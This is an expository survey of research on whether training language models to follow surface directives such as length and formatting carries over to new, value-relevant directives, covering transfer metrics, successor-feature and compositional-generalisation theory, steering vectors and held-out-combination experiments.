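# Does training a model to follow directives about some features make it steerable on new, value-relevant ones?

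## The question, the terms and how transfer is measured

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers train it further to follow instructions. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of requests that end in "be concise" or "use bullet points", and rewards every answer that complies. A hospital then uses the model in a chat service and gives it an instruction that appeared in no training example, "put the interests of people outside the conversation first". A visitor with a cough asks how to get past the desk of an infection ward. To follow the hospital's instruction, the model has to give the interests of the patients on the ward more weight than the visitor's. It is far from clear that training on brevity and bullet points makes the model more likely to do this.

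A *feature* is a property of a model's output that someone can ask for and check, such as brevity, bullet points or concern for outsiders. A *directive* is an instruction that asks for a feature to be present, absent or at a certain level. Brevity and bullet points are *surface features*, which are features of form that a checker can confirm without moral or social judgment. Concern for outsiders is a *value-relevant feature*, because checking for it requires someone to judge what is good, harmful, fair or honest. *Steerability* is how closely a model's output matches what people asked for across many different goals. Some researchers measure it as a distance between the requested and delivered levels of features.

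The two kinds of feature differ greatly in how hard they are to check. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) separates hard constraints such as length and format, which a rule or a few lines of code can verify, from soft ones such as style and coherence, which need a judge model, a second language model that scores the output against stated criteria. IFEval, the most popular test of this skill, has 25 types of constraint, each checked by a short Python function. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, could therefore add constraints to ordinary requests to make 60,000 to 100,000 training prompts for a typical experiment, and use similar functions to check the responses. They concede that software cannot easily verify everything users ask for. For example, nobody has a Python function that checks whether a response considers the interests of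 hospital patients.

But much of what developers want is value-relevant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally prefers good judgment to strict rules because judgment can adapt to novel situations, even though this means losing some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Both are *specifications*, documents of principles or rules that describe a model's intended behaviour. If control over form carried over to principles like these, a developer could train on word counts and avoid much of the expensive judging. If it does not, each new principle needs its own examples and judges, and a hospital could not use an excellent formatting score to predict how a model would treat its patients.

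### Grades of novelty

Researchers test for this by *holding out* some features, which means leaving them out of training and then checking whether the model follows directives about them. Held-out directives can range from very close to the training data to very far from it. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the field, distinguishes six types of generalisation, but for directives a scale of increasing distance is more useful.

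| Grade of novelty | Directive in training | Directive at test |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | "with at least 400 words" | "the post should be at least 400 words long" |
| New level of a known feature | "at most 600 words" | "at most 610 words" |
| New combination of known features | "be formal" and "be brief", in separate requests | "be formal and brief" |
| New surface feature | length and bullet points | "write two statements for every question" |
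| New value-relevant feature | length and bullet points | "put the interests of people outside the conversation first" |

Even a small change to a prompt can make a model fail an instruction it otherwise follows. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on ten versions of each of IFEval's 541 prompts: the original, three rephrasings, three with a harmless extra request, and three with an altered number or task. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the originals but passed all ten versions for only 78.4% of the prompts. Random failures would have produced a larger drop. If GPT-5 had passed every version 95.9% of the time and failed at random, it would have passed all ten for only about 66% of the prompts, so its failures evidently cluster on the same prompts.

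Models also have trouble with new levels of a feature. In a pilot with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, Dong and colleagues found that changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many cases fail. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, for example, and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. It scored consistently below a model trained on the tested range. A third model, trained on a wider range that included the tested one, did about as well as the model trained on the exact range and often better, so more varied training does seem to help a model handle more levels of a feature.

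Scores on combinations of features need more careful interpretation than they usually get. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on up to twelve program-checked constraints at a time. With eight constraints, the models satisfied each one about 41% of the time and all eight together 5.7% of the time. Failures were nearly independent, so the drop came mostly from multiplying probabilities and hardly at all from clashes between particular constraints. A low score on a held-out combination is therefore weak evidence of a failure to combine unless the single-feature scores are reported with it. A high score can also mislead if the combination appeared in the training data unnoticed (combination leakage).

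The step from a new surface feature to a new value-relevant one is the longest on the scale. Controlling the ratio of statements to questions still requires counting and formatting, which length limits also exercise. Showing concern for outsiders requires neither, but both tasks could draw on a general habit of treating directives as binding, whatever they ask for. The central question is whether training creates such a habit, separate from the particular skills.

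### What obedience takes

To follow a directive, a model must understand the words, represent the feature, shape its output by that feature, and balance the directive against other aims. Any of these steps can fail while the others work.

A model might misunderstand a directive, for example by taking "people outside the conversation" to mean the visitor's family waiting in the car park. It could then serve the family's interests faultlessly and still put the ward at risk.

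To represent a feature, a model needs some internal quantity that tracks it. *AdaptiveK* (2025) lists studies that found sentiment, topic, political ideology, truthfulness and safety as directions in models' internal activations, so models already represent several value-relevant features at least to some extent. Those representations may be unsound, however. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, and found that they could appear to understand an idea while representing it in conflicting ways, so a model could define fairness correctly but still track it poorly.

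Failures of shaping are the easiest to see. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reproduces a case in which a small model was asked for two poems totalling at least 300 words. Its written reasoning took account of the rule, but the poems broke it. Vasileva measures such cases by subtracting the pass rate from a score that gives partial credit for near misses. For example, writing 48 words against a target of 50 earns about 0.96 in partial credit but counts as a fail. The gap was largest for constraints that need tracking throughout the text, and performance on these also fell fastest as more constraints were added. For values, *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the values that models stated with the actions they chose. The highest agreement rate was 0.653, for GPT-4o mini, a model now long out of date.

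A compliant output also doesn't prove that the earlier steps went well. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), for example, describes GPT-4 writing a compelling story and then answering a simple question about it incorrectly.

Balancing means weighing a directive against everything else the model is supposed to do. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a text that must be both "comprehensive" and "within 200 words". Pyatkin and colleagues asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Many models prioritized the recipe, while models trained on constraints tended to follow the constraint at the recipe's expense. One of their trained models also fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality. Training that rewards meeting a constraint regardless of its effect on the rest of the answer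 could strengthen the shaping step while teaching poor balancing. This matters in the hospital's case because "first" in its directive is an instruction about how much weight to give one consideration relative to others.

A good test distinguishes these failures. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tells models not to give a task's usual answer, then scores them against that answer. A high score means the model can do the task but ignored the instruction.

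### From control codes to system prompts

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), an early attempt to direct a model with labels, put a *control code* such as "Reviews" or "Horror" in front of every training text. The model learned p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, c), the probability of each next piece of text given the text so far and the code c. Given the codes for a review and a rating of 1.0, it wrote a complaint, and with a rating of 5.0 it wrote praise. Web addresses also worked as codes. Given an invented news address about a president meeting a prime minister, the model named Bush and Blair when the address was dated 2007, and Obama and Cameron when it was dated 2014. The politics code also worked with a French opening, although the two were never paired in training. The paper shows only one sample of this and does not report how often it worked.

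A model steered by labels can follow almost none beyond those it was trained on. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) compared methods on seven topics and found that CTRL had no matching control code for two of them, military and space. CTRL was even less equipped for values. Keskar and colleagues, who built it, state that it has no notion of whether an association is good or bad, right or wrong.

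*Instruction tuning* replaced the labels with sentences, so that users could at least ask for any feature. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) rewrote 62 datasets as instructions, grouped them into twelve clusters by task type, and tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on all the clusters except the one being tested. A dataset counted as unseen only if training had included nothing from any cluster it belonged to. The tuned model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in the prompt. Scores on held-out clusters generally rose as training clusters were added, and fell substantially when the instructions were removed from the training data, so the gains came partly from the instructions themselves. However, tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse on held-out tasks, and it helped little where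 the instruction was redundant, as in finishing a sentence. The result is encouraging for the hospital but doesn't settle its case, because a new task is not the same as a new feature of the output.

*Preference training* added people's judgments of model outputs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a team of 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked models' outputs. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. In qualitative probes, the resulting model followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that models can generalise the notion of "following instructions".

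Deployers now give standing directives in a *system prompt*, text placed before the conversation stating how the model should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command for such directives, in which the model follows the specification along with applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Earlier methods of training models to follow directives included control codes, instruction tuning and the first preference training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which programs check the output, came next. It was followed by rewards based on expert-written rubrics, as in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026).

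### Measuring transfer

The simplest measure of carry-over is the *transfer ratio*:

transfer ratio = gain on held-out features ÷ gain on trained features

Both gains must be measured from the same model or baseline. In a made-up example, training raises obedience on trained features from 40% to 80% and on held-out ones from 40% to 50%. The gains are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the ratio is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. A ratio of 0 means no transfer, and a ratio of 1 means equal gains. The ratio is negative when training lowers obedience on held-out features, much as tuning made the small models in Wei and colleagues' study worse at held-out tasks.

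The trouble starts when the starting points differ. Let trained features rise from 80% to 95% and held-out ones from 40% to 55%. Both gained 15 points and the ratio is a perfect 1, but the trained features had only 20 points left to gain, and the held-out ones still fail almost half the time. The alternative is the *share of remaining errors removed*:

share removed = (score after − score before) ÷ (100 − score before)

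This gives 75% for the trained features and 25% for the held-out ones, which makes transfer look much weaker. In the first example, where both began at 40%, the shares are 67% and 17%, and the held-out share divided by the trained share is again 0.25.

The two measures can disagree widely on real data. A model trained by Pyatkin and colleagues rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval, whose constraint types it had trained on, and from 25.5 to 44.6 on a test of unseen constraints. The transfer ratio is 1.72, which would suggest that training helped more on the unseen constraints. By share of errors removed, it helped more on IFEval, where it eliminated 59% of the failures, compared with 26% on the unseen constraints.

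The share of errors has its own weaknesses. It is unstable near the ceiling. A score of 95.9% on IFEval leaves about 22 failures among 541 prompts, so passing one more prompt moves the share by 4.5 points. It also assumes that a score of 100 is possible. Dong and colleagues found flawed or ambiguous prompts even in IFEval, which is scored by programs. For value-relevant features, where competent judges disagree, the true ceiling is lower and its exact level is unknown. A study that reports only a ratio or a share, without the four raw scores, is hard to interpret.

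### What pretraining has already taught

The main confound, which no choice of formula removes, is that later training may bring out an ability the model already has instead of creating one. Before any training on directives, a model goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict enormous quantities of text, including many examples of brevity, bullet points, fairness and harm. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call training *elicitation* if it makes behaviour that the model can already practically produce under a finite budget more frequent, and *creation* if it extends what the model can practically produce. They place many forms of instruction following, format control and stylistic alignment under elicitation.

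Their argument rests on the usual form of reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs but penalises distance from the starting model. The best policy under that objective is

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

where p₀ is the starting model's probability of answer y to prompt x, R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward multiplies what is already there. An answer that begins a thousand times rarer than its rival draws level once its advantage in reward, divided by β, reaches about 6.9. An answer that the starting model never produces in practice gives the training nothing to multiply.

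There is good evidence that models can largely follow instructions before they are trained to do so. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on answers alone, with the instructions deleted. The resulting Llama-2-7B won 43% of comparisons against an instruction-tuned version of the same model, while the untuned model won 2.4%. Tuning only on poetry gave a win rate of about 23%, and adjusting the untuned model's word probabilities with three handwritten rules gave 24.4%. Tuning on chess games had no effect. *VerIF* (2025) found that two models that had not yet had reinforcement learning improved by more than 20% on IFEval when allowed 64 attempts at each prompt, which suggests they could already produce compliant answers, but not reliably.

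Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much added information a model needs to reach a given score. Pretraining raised Olmo3-7B's best attainable IFEval score from 26.6% to 68.5%, but reaching that score took an adaptation of about three megabytes. After post-training, anything beyond roughly a kilobyte made little difference, so post-training had made an already attainable score easy to reach. The post-training data included IFEval training material, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the effect.

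Elicitation has limits, and it may fail to make a model combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chained arithmetic problems. If earlier examples had shown two-step chains, reinforcement learning taught the model to solve longer ones. Without those examples it achieved nothing, although the model could solve every part. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reports the same pattern in three small models. The question remains open, because *Select and Improve* cites an earlier study in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had.

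The distinction hardly matters to the hospital, which only needs its directive to work, but it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to predict how the model will respond to the next directive. Pretraining text covers contagion and duties to third parties at length, but contains much less about an unusual ranking of whose interests count. Training that only elicits what the model already learned could therefore succeed with "be fair" and fail with a policy that someone wrote last week. Researchers can reduce this confound by testing the starting model on the same held-out directives, with many attempts at each, and by inventing features that no pretraining text defines. Invented surface features are easy to score, but invented values are much harder because the judges have to learn them too.

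## What theory says about control over features never trained

A theorem could cover every feature that meets its conditions, including features no one thought to hold out in an experiment. The closest results concern much simpler systems than language models, such as agents that collect objects in a maze and programs that draw or classify small images. They are still useful because they state the exact conditions under which control carries over, and researchers can check some of those conditions in language models.

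### Control as a choice of weights

The cleanest case comes from reinforcement learning. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent whose surroundings stay the same while its goal changes. They assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features:

r = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φ_d w_d

Here φ lists how much of each feature the step produces, and w lists how much each feature is worth under the current goal. For an animal, the features might be food and water, and their weights would change as it gets hungry or thirsty. For a language model, a step would be writing the next piece of text. The features might be brevity and formality, and a directive would set their weights.

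A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *successor features* of policy i, written ψᵢ(s,a), are the totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows the policy from then on:

ψᵢ(s,a) = E[φₜ₊₁ + γφₜ₊₂ + γ²φₜ₊₃ + …]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The totals don't depend on the weights, so the agent can learn them once and reuse them. The value of the policy under any weights is simply

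Qᵢ(s,a) = ψᵢ(s,a) · w

In a made-up example, one policy yields an expected 5 units of brevity and 1 of formality, and another yields 2 and 4. If only brevity counts, the policies are worth 5 and 2. If the weights change to 0.3 for brevity and 0.7 for formality, the policies are worth 2.2 and 3.4. The agent can therefore calculate that the second policy is now better without trying either one under the new goal.

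The agent doesn't have to stick with one policy. At each step it works out what every available action would be worth under every policy it knows, and takes the action with the highest value:

choose the action a that maximises maxᵢ Qᵢ(s,a)

Barreto and colleagues prove that, with exact values, this rule does at least as well as every known policy, and it can do better by switching between them. They also limit how far it can fall short of the best possible policy for the new goal:

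loss ≤ 2/(1−γ) · (φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

The term ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the new weights and those of trained goal j, so the minimum is the distance to the nearest trained goal. φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector, and ε is the largest error in the agent's value estimates.

If the rewards under two goals differ by at most δ at each step, their discounted totals differ by at most δ/(1−γ). The proof uses this gap twice, once to compare the best achievable values under the two goals and once to evaluate the old policy under the new goal, so the bound has a factor of 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, δ is at most φ_max times the distance between the weights.

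This guarantee formalizes the intuition that an agent should do well on a goal similar to one it trained on, but it is loose. In the maze experiment γ was 0.95, which makes the first factor 40. If φ_max is 1, weights 0.1 away from a trained goal allow a loss of up to 4, in a maze where twelve objects and an exit could never yield more than 13. For long texts γ would have to be closer to 1, and at 0.99 the factor is 200.

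In practice the agent did much better than the bound guarantees. The maze held three classes of object, and the experimenters set a new goal every 20,000 steps by changing how much each class was worth, for 250 goals in all. The agent's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which got about double the return of an agent that learned each goal from scratch.

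In another of their experiments, a simulated robot arm trained to reach four of twelve target positions also improved at reaching the other eight. Its features were the distances to all twelve targets, so it tracked the distance to each untrained target throughout training and needed only new weights to aim for it. The equivalent for directives is a new instruction about a feature already tracked in training, so this experiment does not show transfer to new features.

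### A feature outside the list

The equation r = φ · w can represent any reward if the designer is free to add that reward to φ as another feature. It becomes restrictive when φ is fixed before the new goal is known. Suppose φ covers only brevity, bullet points and warnings, and the hospital's visitor asks how to get past the ward's desk. One answer explains how, and another suggests phoning the patient. If both answers are equally brief, use the same number of bullet points and contain a warning, they have the same φ. Every choice of w then gives them the same reward, so none can express the hospital's preference between them.

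Some directives will fall partly inside the trained features and partly outside. As an illustration with invented numbers, let the new directive be a vector u of length 1. It has a component of 0.6 along a direction a that training covered, and 0.8 along a perpendicular direction b that it did not:

u = 0.6a + 0.8b, with 0.6² + 0.8² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1

Trained control covers 36% of the directive's squared length. A model that can move only along a makes 0.6 units of progress on the directive for each unit it moves. One full unit of progress therefore takes about 1.67 units along a, although the directive includes only 0.6, and the model still produces none of b. If a stands for adding warnings, the hospital's model would still give the visitor directions past the desk, along with warnings about infection that grow sterner than the directive requires. Anyone who scored the answers only by their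 warnings would think the directive had worked.

No mixture of the trained features comes closer to u than 0.6a, which is 0.8 away. Training on a thousand more goals built from those features would leave that distance unchanged, and only training that includes some of b can reduce it. This is the strongest theoretical reason to doubt that a longer list of formatting constraints will, by itself, produce control over values.

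The 36% is also an overestimate if directives point in arbitrary directions. In a space of 1,000 independent features, training on 25 of them, one for each IFEval constraint type, covers on average 2.5% of the squared length of a randomly chosen direction. But real directives are not random, and a model that has learned to add disclaimers has probably learned something about caution.

Theory does offer a guarantee for goals outside the list, though a weaker one. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, let the true reward r be anything at all and compare it with a reward r′ that the features can express, ideally the closest one:

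loss ≤ 2/(1−γ) · (‖r − r′‖ + minⱼ ‖r′ − rⱼ‖ + ε)

The bars now stand for the largest difference over all situations and actions. The first term measures what the features miss, and it is zero when the goal is on the list. They conclude that performance should "degrade gracefully" as goals move away from the listed features. That is reasonable for an agent in a maze that misjudges the value of a few objects, but less reassuring for the hospital, because the agent still acts on r′, which may leave out what the directive was meant to achieve.

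The 2018 paper also shows that the rewards of trained goals can themselves serve as features, as long as enough of them are independent. So a developer can ask the more practical question of whether a weighted sum of the rewards for trained directives would approximate the reward for the new one. Rewards for counting sentences and controlling punctuation might partly approximate the reward for "write two statements for every question", but it is hard to see what mixture of rewards for brevity and bullet points would approximate a reward for favouring the patients on the ward.

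But a language model's response to a directive need not be a weighted sum of features, and a model might work out a new feature from old ones by analogy or by applying a rule. Even if the linear picture were roughly right, φ would include whatever features the model learned to track in pretraining, not just those that developers used in training. These could well include harm to third parties. The hospital's directive would then concern a feature already in φ, and the model would only have to translate the directive into the right weights.

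In the maze, the agent had to estimate its weights from the rewards it received. Barreto and colleagues mention that the weights could instead be a function of what the agent observes, so that it knows the goal before it receives any reward. A model that reads a directive is in roughly that position. The optimistic view is that pretraining supplies the features and training on directives teaches the model to convert instructions into weights, even for features it wasn't trained on. The pessimistic view is that the model learns only the conversions that training rewards.

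### Combining known parts

Weighted sums are also a poor description of how features of text combine. In a formal joke, for example, the formality changes what is funny instead of simply being added to the joke. The theory of *compositional generalisation* is about when a system that has learned some parts can handle new combinations of them, and it allows the parts to combine in more complicated ways than a weighted sum.

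Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, describe an output as

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

where z₁ to z_K describe the parts, each function φ_k (no longer a list of features) turns one description into a part, and the *composition function* C assembles the parts. Their example is a picture of two small shapes, where C lays one on top of the other. They prove that a model that matches the true process perfectly on its training data will also match it on new combinations, given several conditions. The model must use the same C. Training must have included every value of every part that appears in the test, although not every combination. The training examples must also be varied enough to reveal what each part contributes. If one shape always hides the same corner of the other, for example, the model can't learn what that corner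 looks like. The remaining conditions are technical, such as smoothness.

The equivalent problem with directives would arise if every request for formality also demanded a one-word answer. The model would see "be formal" many times but learn very little about formal prose.

Their experiments show how much depends on knowing C. In training, one shape stayed in a base configuration while the other varied. They used R² to measure how well each model reproduced the pictures, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. An ordinary network scored 0.948 on pictures of the trained kind and −0.500 over the full range of combinations. A network with C built in scored 0.957 and 0.951 on the same two tests. When they removed some positions of one shape from the training data, the network with C built in failed at exactly those positions.

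The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A version of the network that broke the variety condition still scored 0.979 over the full range. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that a built-in tendency, such as treating a shape the same way wherever it appears, could let a model cope with some gaps. Pretraining might give a language model a similar tendency.

The theorem offers some support for expecting a model trained on each of "be formal" and "be brief" to follow both together, provided that it has learned how the two interact. Wiedemer and colleagues note that in language C is unknown and has to be learned. A held-out feature doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because its values never appeared in training. The theorem therefore doesn't cover new surface features or new value-relevant features, however well a model combines the old ones.

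In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) analyze what ordinary statistical learning does when the model is not assumed to know C. They study *kernel models*, which predict the answer for a new input by weighting each training example by its similarity to that input. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel models, and so does fine-tuning under some conditions. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

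They prove that such a model can only add up values for the parts and combinations of parts that it saw in training. For an input with two parts, its output on a training example can be

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

The last term lets it fit any training data. For an unseen pair, that term is missing, leaving only f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

This rules out some simple kinds of reasoning. Suppose A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, and the model should output +1 for a pair from the same group and −1 for a mixed pair. If none of these pairs were in the training data, then f(A,B) + f(D,E) must equal f(A,E) + f(D,B), because both sides add up the same four values. But the correct answers would make the left side 2 and the right side −2. The model therefore can't generalize from "A is equivalent to B" and "B is equivalent to C" to "A is equivalent to C". It can generalize from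 "A beats B" and "B beats C" to "A beats C", because an ordering only requires giving each item a score.

A model can in principle handle tasks where the context decides which feature matters, as long as training has paired each context with each relevant feature. The hospital's directive works like a context because it changes how much weight each person's interests should get, rather than asking for a particular kind of sentence. Under the theorem, a model trained to follow the directive in conversations about visiting hours could follow it in new ones that combine the same considerations, but could not apply it to a consideration that had never appeared alongside it.

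In the theory, a part that never appeared in training contributes nothing, so the model gives the same output for any two completely new directives, even if one concerns patients and the other concerns commas. This follows from the assumption about similarity, which makes all unseen parts equally unlike everything in the training data. The theory differs most from language models on this point, because a pretrained model very likely represents "put the interests of people outside the conversation first" as closer to "be considerate" than to "use bullet points", and can build on that resemblance.

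Even on tasks that kernel models can solve, Lippl and Stachenfeld found two ways to fail. In a *memorisation leak*, the model relies partly on the memorised pair term, which is missing when the pair is new. On tasks that require adding two hidden numbers, they derive that the answer for a new pair shrinks by the factor

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S is how strongly the model represents each single part (at most 0.5) and p is the number of values that training paired with everything else. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is about 0.67, so the model answers 4 when the sum is 6. With p = 3 it recovers 86% of the sum. A model could similarly follow two directives in an unseen combination, but more weakly than it follows either in a familiar one.

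A model takes a *shortcut* when it relies on an accidental pattern in the training data. In one version of the context task, the context alone predicted two-thirds of the training answers. Many kernel models relied on this pattern and got every test case wrong. Deep image networks trained on the same task scored below chance, but they scored above chance when the pattern was weaker. Similarly, if every training example for a directive about outsiders involved an obviously dangerous request, the model could learn to refuse dangerous requests and ignore the directive entirely.

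Lippl and Stachenfeld confirmed most of their predictions on three types of image network. They did not test large language models, and they point out that other ways of learning could escape the limits. Experiments on unseen combinations of directives could test whether language models escape them.

### Whether features are separately adjustable

Under the linear theory, a model can turn each feature up or down independently. Researchers can test this in language models with *steering vectors*, directions added to a model's internal activations to make it show more or less of a feature. If a feature has its own direction, adding that direction should have the same effect on every input.

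Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tried this with 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. Another language model wrote most of them to test for traits such as a preference for immediate rewards. For each dataset, they took the average difference in activations between answers that showed the trait and answers that did not. They added this vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply the model's preference for the answer showing the trait rose with strength. The models were Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, both small and old by current standards.

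The effect varied greatly from one input to another within every dataset. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the inputs, which an average would not show. Part of this variation came from the answer labels. Although the experimenters had balanced the labels, some vectors worked better when the trait's answer was labelled "A" and others when it was labelled "B", so these vectors partly encoded the letter as well as the trait.

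The models may have had a direction for the trait despite these failures. Tan and colleagues suggest that some datasets may have been too small or too poor to reveal it, or that a single label such as "myopic" may cover several behaviours that the model represents separately. Datasets that steered well in one model tended to steer well in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so much of the problem seems to come from how people define a trait and collect examples of it. This problem may be worse for value-relevant features, which are harder to define than word counts.

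Steering vectors that worked on ordinary prompts usually still worked when the experimenters added text encouraging or discouraging the trait. The vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts where the unsteered model already behaved similarly. Tan and colleagues observe that this is awkward because people mostly want to steer models towards things they don't normally do. Tan and colleagues also point out that almost any smooth function looks linear if the change is small enough. But a weighted sum can hold for every new directive only if the same direction works everywhere.

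Newer work gets better results on ordinary attributes. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of control in nine models of 2 to 14 billion parameters: a directive in the prompt, a steering vector at constant strength, and the same vector with a *gate*. The gate is a small trained component that sets the vector's strength from the model's current state. The scores combine how well the answer shows the attribute with how relevant the answer is to the question.

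| Attribute | Directive in the prompt | Constant vector | Gated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 96.6 | 94.7 | 97.1 |
| Arabic | 93.0 | 64.1 | 86.1 |
| Humorous | 83.9 | 61.5 | 75.8 |
| Serious | 98.2 | 96.5 | 97.6 |
| Formal | 99.2 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| Informal | 41.5 | 48.1 | 15.4 |

Control can differ greatly between opposite ends of one attribute. All three methods produced formal answers almost perfectly and informal ones poorly, and the gate made the informal results much worse. The models probably write formally by default, in which case a score of 99 for formality is weak evidence of control.

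Combining attributes was harder. Over 126 pairs of a language and a behaviour, some of them safety-related, constant vectors averaged 49.6, separately trained gates 64.8, and directives in the prompt 72.4. The directions were close to perpendicular, so in the linear picture each should have worked without disturbing the other, but their effects interacted as they passed through the model. Separate directions are evidently not enough to control features independently. Directives in prompts can also cause unrequested changes in other features.

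Gates trained together reached 82.5, but Gurgurov and colleagues trained them on every combination they tested, so this shows that the combinations are achievable without showing that a model can generalise to them. The 64.8 for separately trained gates is the better guide to unseen combinations. The behaviour directions did transfer to some extent, since they came only from English texts and still worked alongside other target languages.

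None of this provides control over a feature without examples of it. Each direction came from 900 texts that showed the attribute and 900 that did not. To steer a model this way, the hospital would have to collect hundreds of answers that put outsiders first and hundreds that don't, which it hoped to avoid by writing a directive.

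## Experiments that hold out combinations of known features

Deployers rarely give just one directive. In its system prompt, the hospital might ask for short answers in Spanish that offer no diagnosis and put outsiders first. Twenty directives can form 190 pairs and 15,504 sets of five, so developers can't train on every combination, and models will often be given ones they weren't trained on. Wiedemer and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a system can handle new combinations of familiar parts. Experiments can test whether language models do so in practice.

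These experiments usually train a model on some combinations of features, such as topic and length, and test it on the others. Every topic and every length still appears somewhere in training. A model that has learned "sports" and "short" separately should be able to write a short sports report even if it never saw that pairing. Some combinations are harder than others, so a low score on the held-out ones means little unless the researchers also know how well a model scores on them when training includes them.

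### New pairings and new topics

Zhang, Glass and He (2022), in *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, tested both new pairings of features and a new topic on the same kind of model, so the two results can be compared directly. They fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the scores themselves are out of date. The training data were news reports labelled with a topic (world, sports, business, or science and technology) and one of three length ranges. A set of grammar rules turned the labels into varied written commands.

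They compared two methods. *Simple conditioning* puts the command in front of each report and trains the model to continue from it. *Classifier guidance* trains a separate classifier to judge whether an unfinished text fits the command, and uses it to adjust the language model's choice of each next piece of text:

p(next piece) ∝ p_model(next piece) × p_classifier(text including that piece fits the command)

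To hold out pairings, they picked one topic and removed the length from every command about it. If the topic was sports, for example, the model still saw sports reports of all lengths, but no command that asked for both sports and a length. To hold out a topic, they deleted every report on it. They repeated both tests for each topic and averaged the results. They also ran the pairing test on Yelp reviews, with five levels of sentiment and five length ranges.

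| Held out of training | Simple conditioning (%) | Classifier guidance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| News: one topic's pairings with length | 61.2 → 59.3 | 91.4 → 54.8 |
| Yelp: one sentiment's pairings with length | 54.7 → 53.7 | 64.0 → 4.6 |
| News: a whole topic | 96.7 → 22.2 | 92.7 → 3.8 |
| News: a whole topic, with extra topics in training | 96.0 → 44.8 | 93.5 → 7.1 |

The first number in each cell is the score after training on all pairings, except in the last two rows, where it is the score on topics that stayed in training. The second number is the score on the held-out directives.

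Simple conditioning did almost as well on new pairings as on familiar ones, though even with full training it got the length right only about two-thirds of the time. Its score of 59.3% still reflects real control over both features, because a model that always hit the topic and picked lengths at random would score about 33%. Classifier guidance did far better than simple conditioning on familiar pairings but worse on new ones, so scores on trained combinations did not predict which method would generalise. Its text also became much less fluent on new pairings. The drop probably occurred because its classifier had never been given a command that paired that topic with a length.

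A new topic was much harder for the model than a new pairing. A version of the model that received no commands wrote about the new topic 0.9% of the time and about a given familiar topic 34.3% of the time. Over these baselines, simple conditioning gained 21.3 points on the new topic and 62.4 on familiar ones, a transfer ratio of 0.34. Zhang and colleagues raised the ratio to 0.71 by adding training topics from three other news collections, leaving out any that overlapped with the original four, but the model still missed the new topic more than half the time.

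Some of the failures were partly right. When "world" was the missing topic, the model sometimes wrote about sports and named several countries. It seems to have approximated the new topic with what it had learned from the others, much as the linear theory predicts for a model that can move only in trained directions. A new kind of feature should be harder than a new topic, because every training command had already taught the model to look for a topic.

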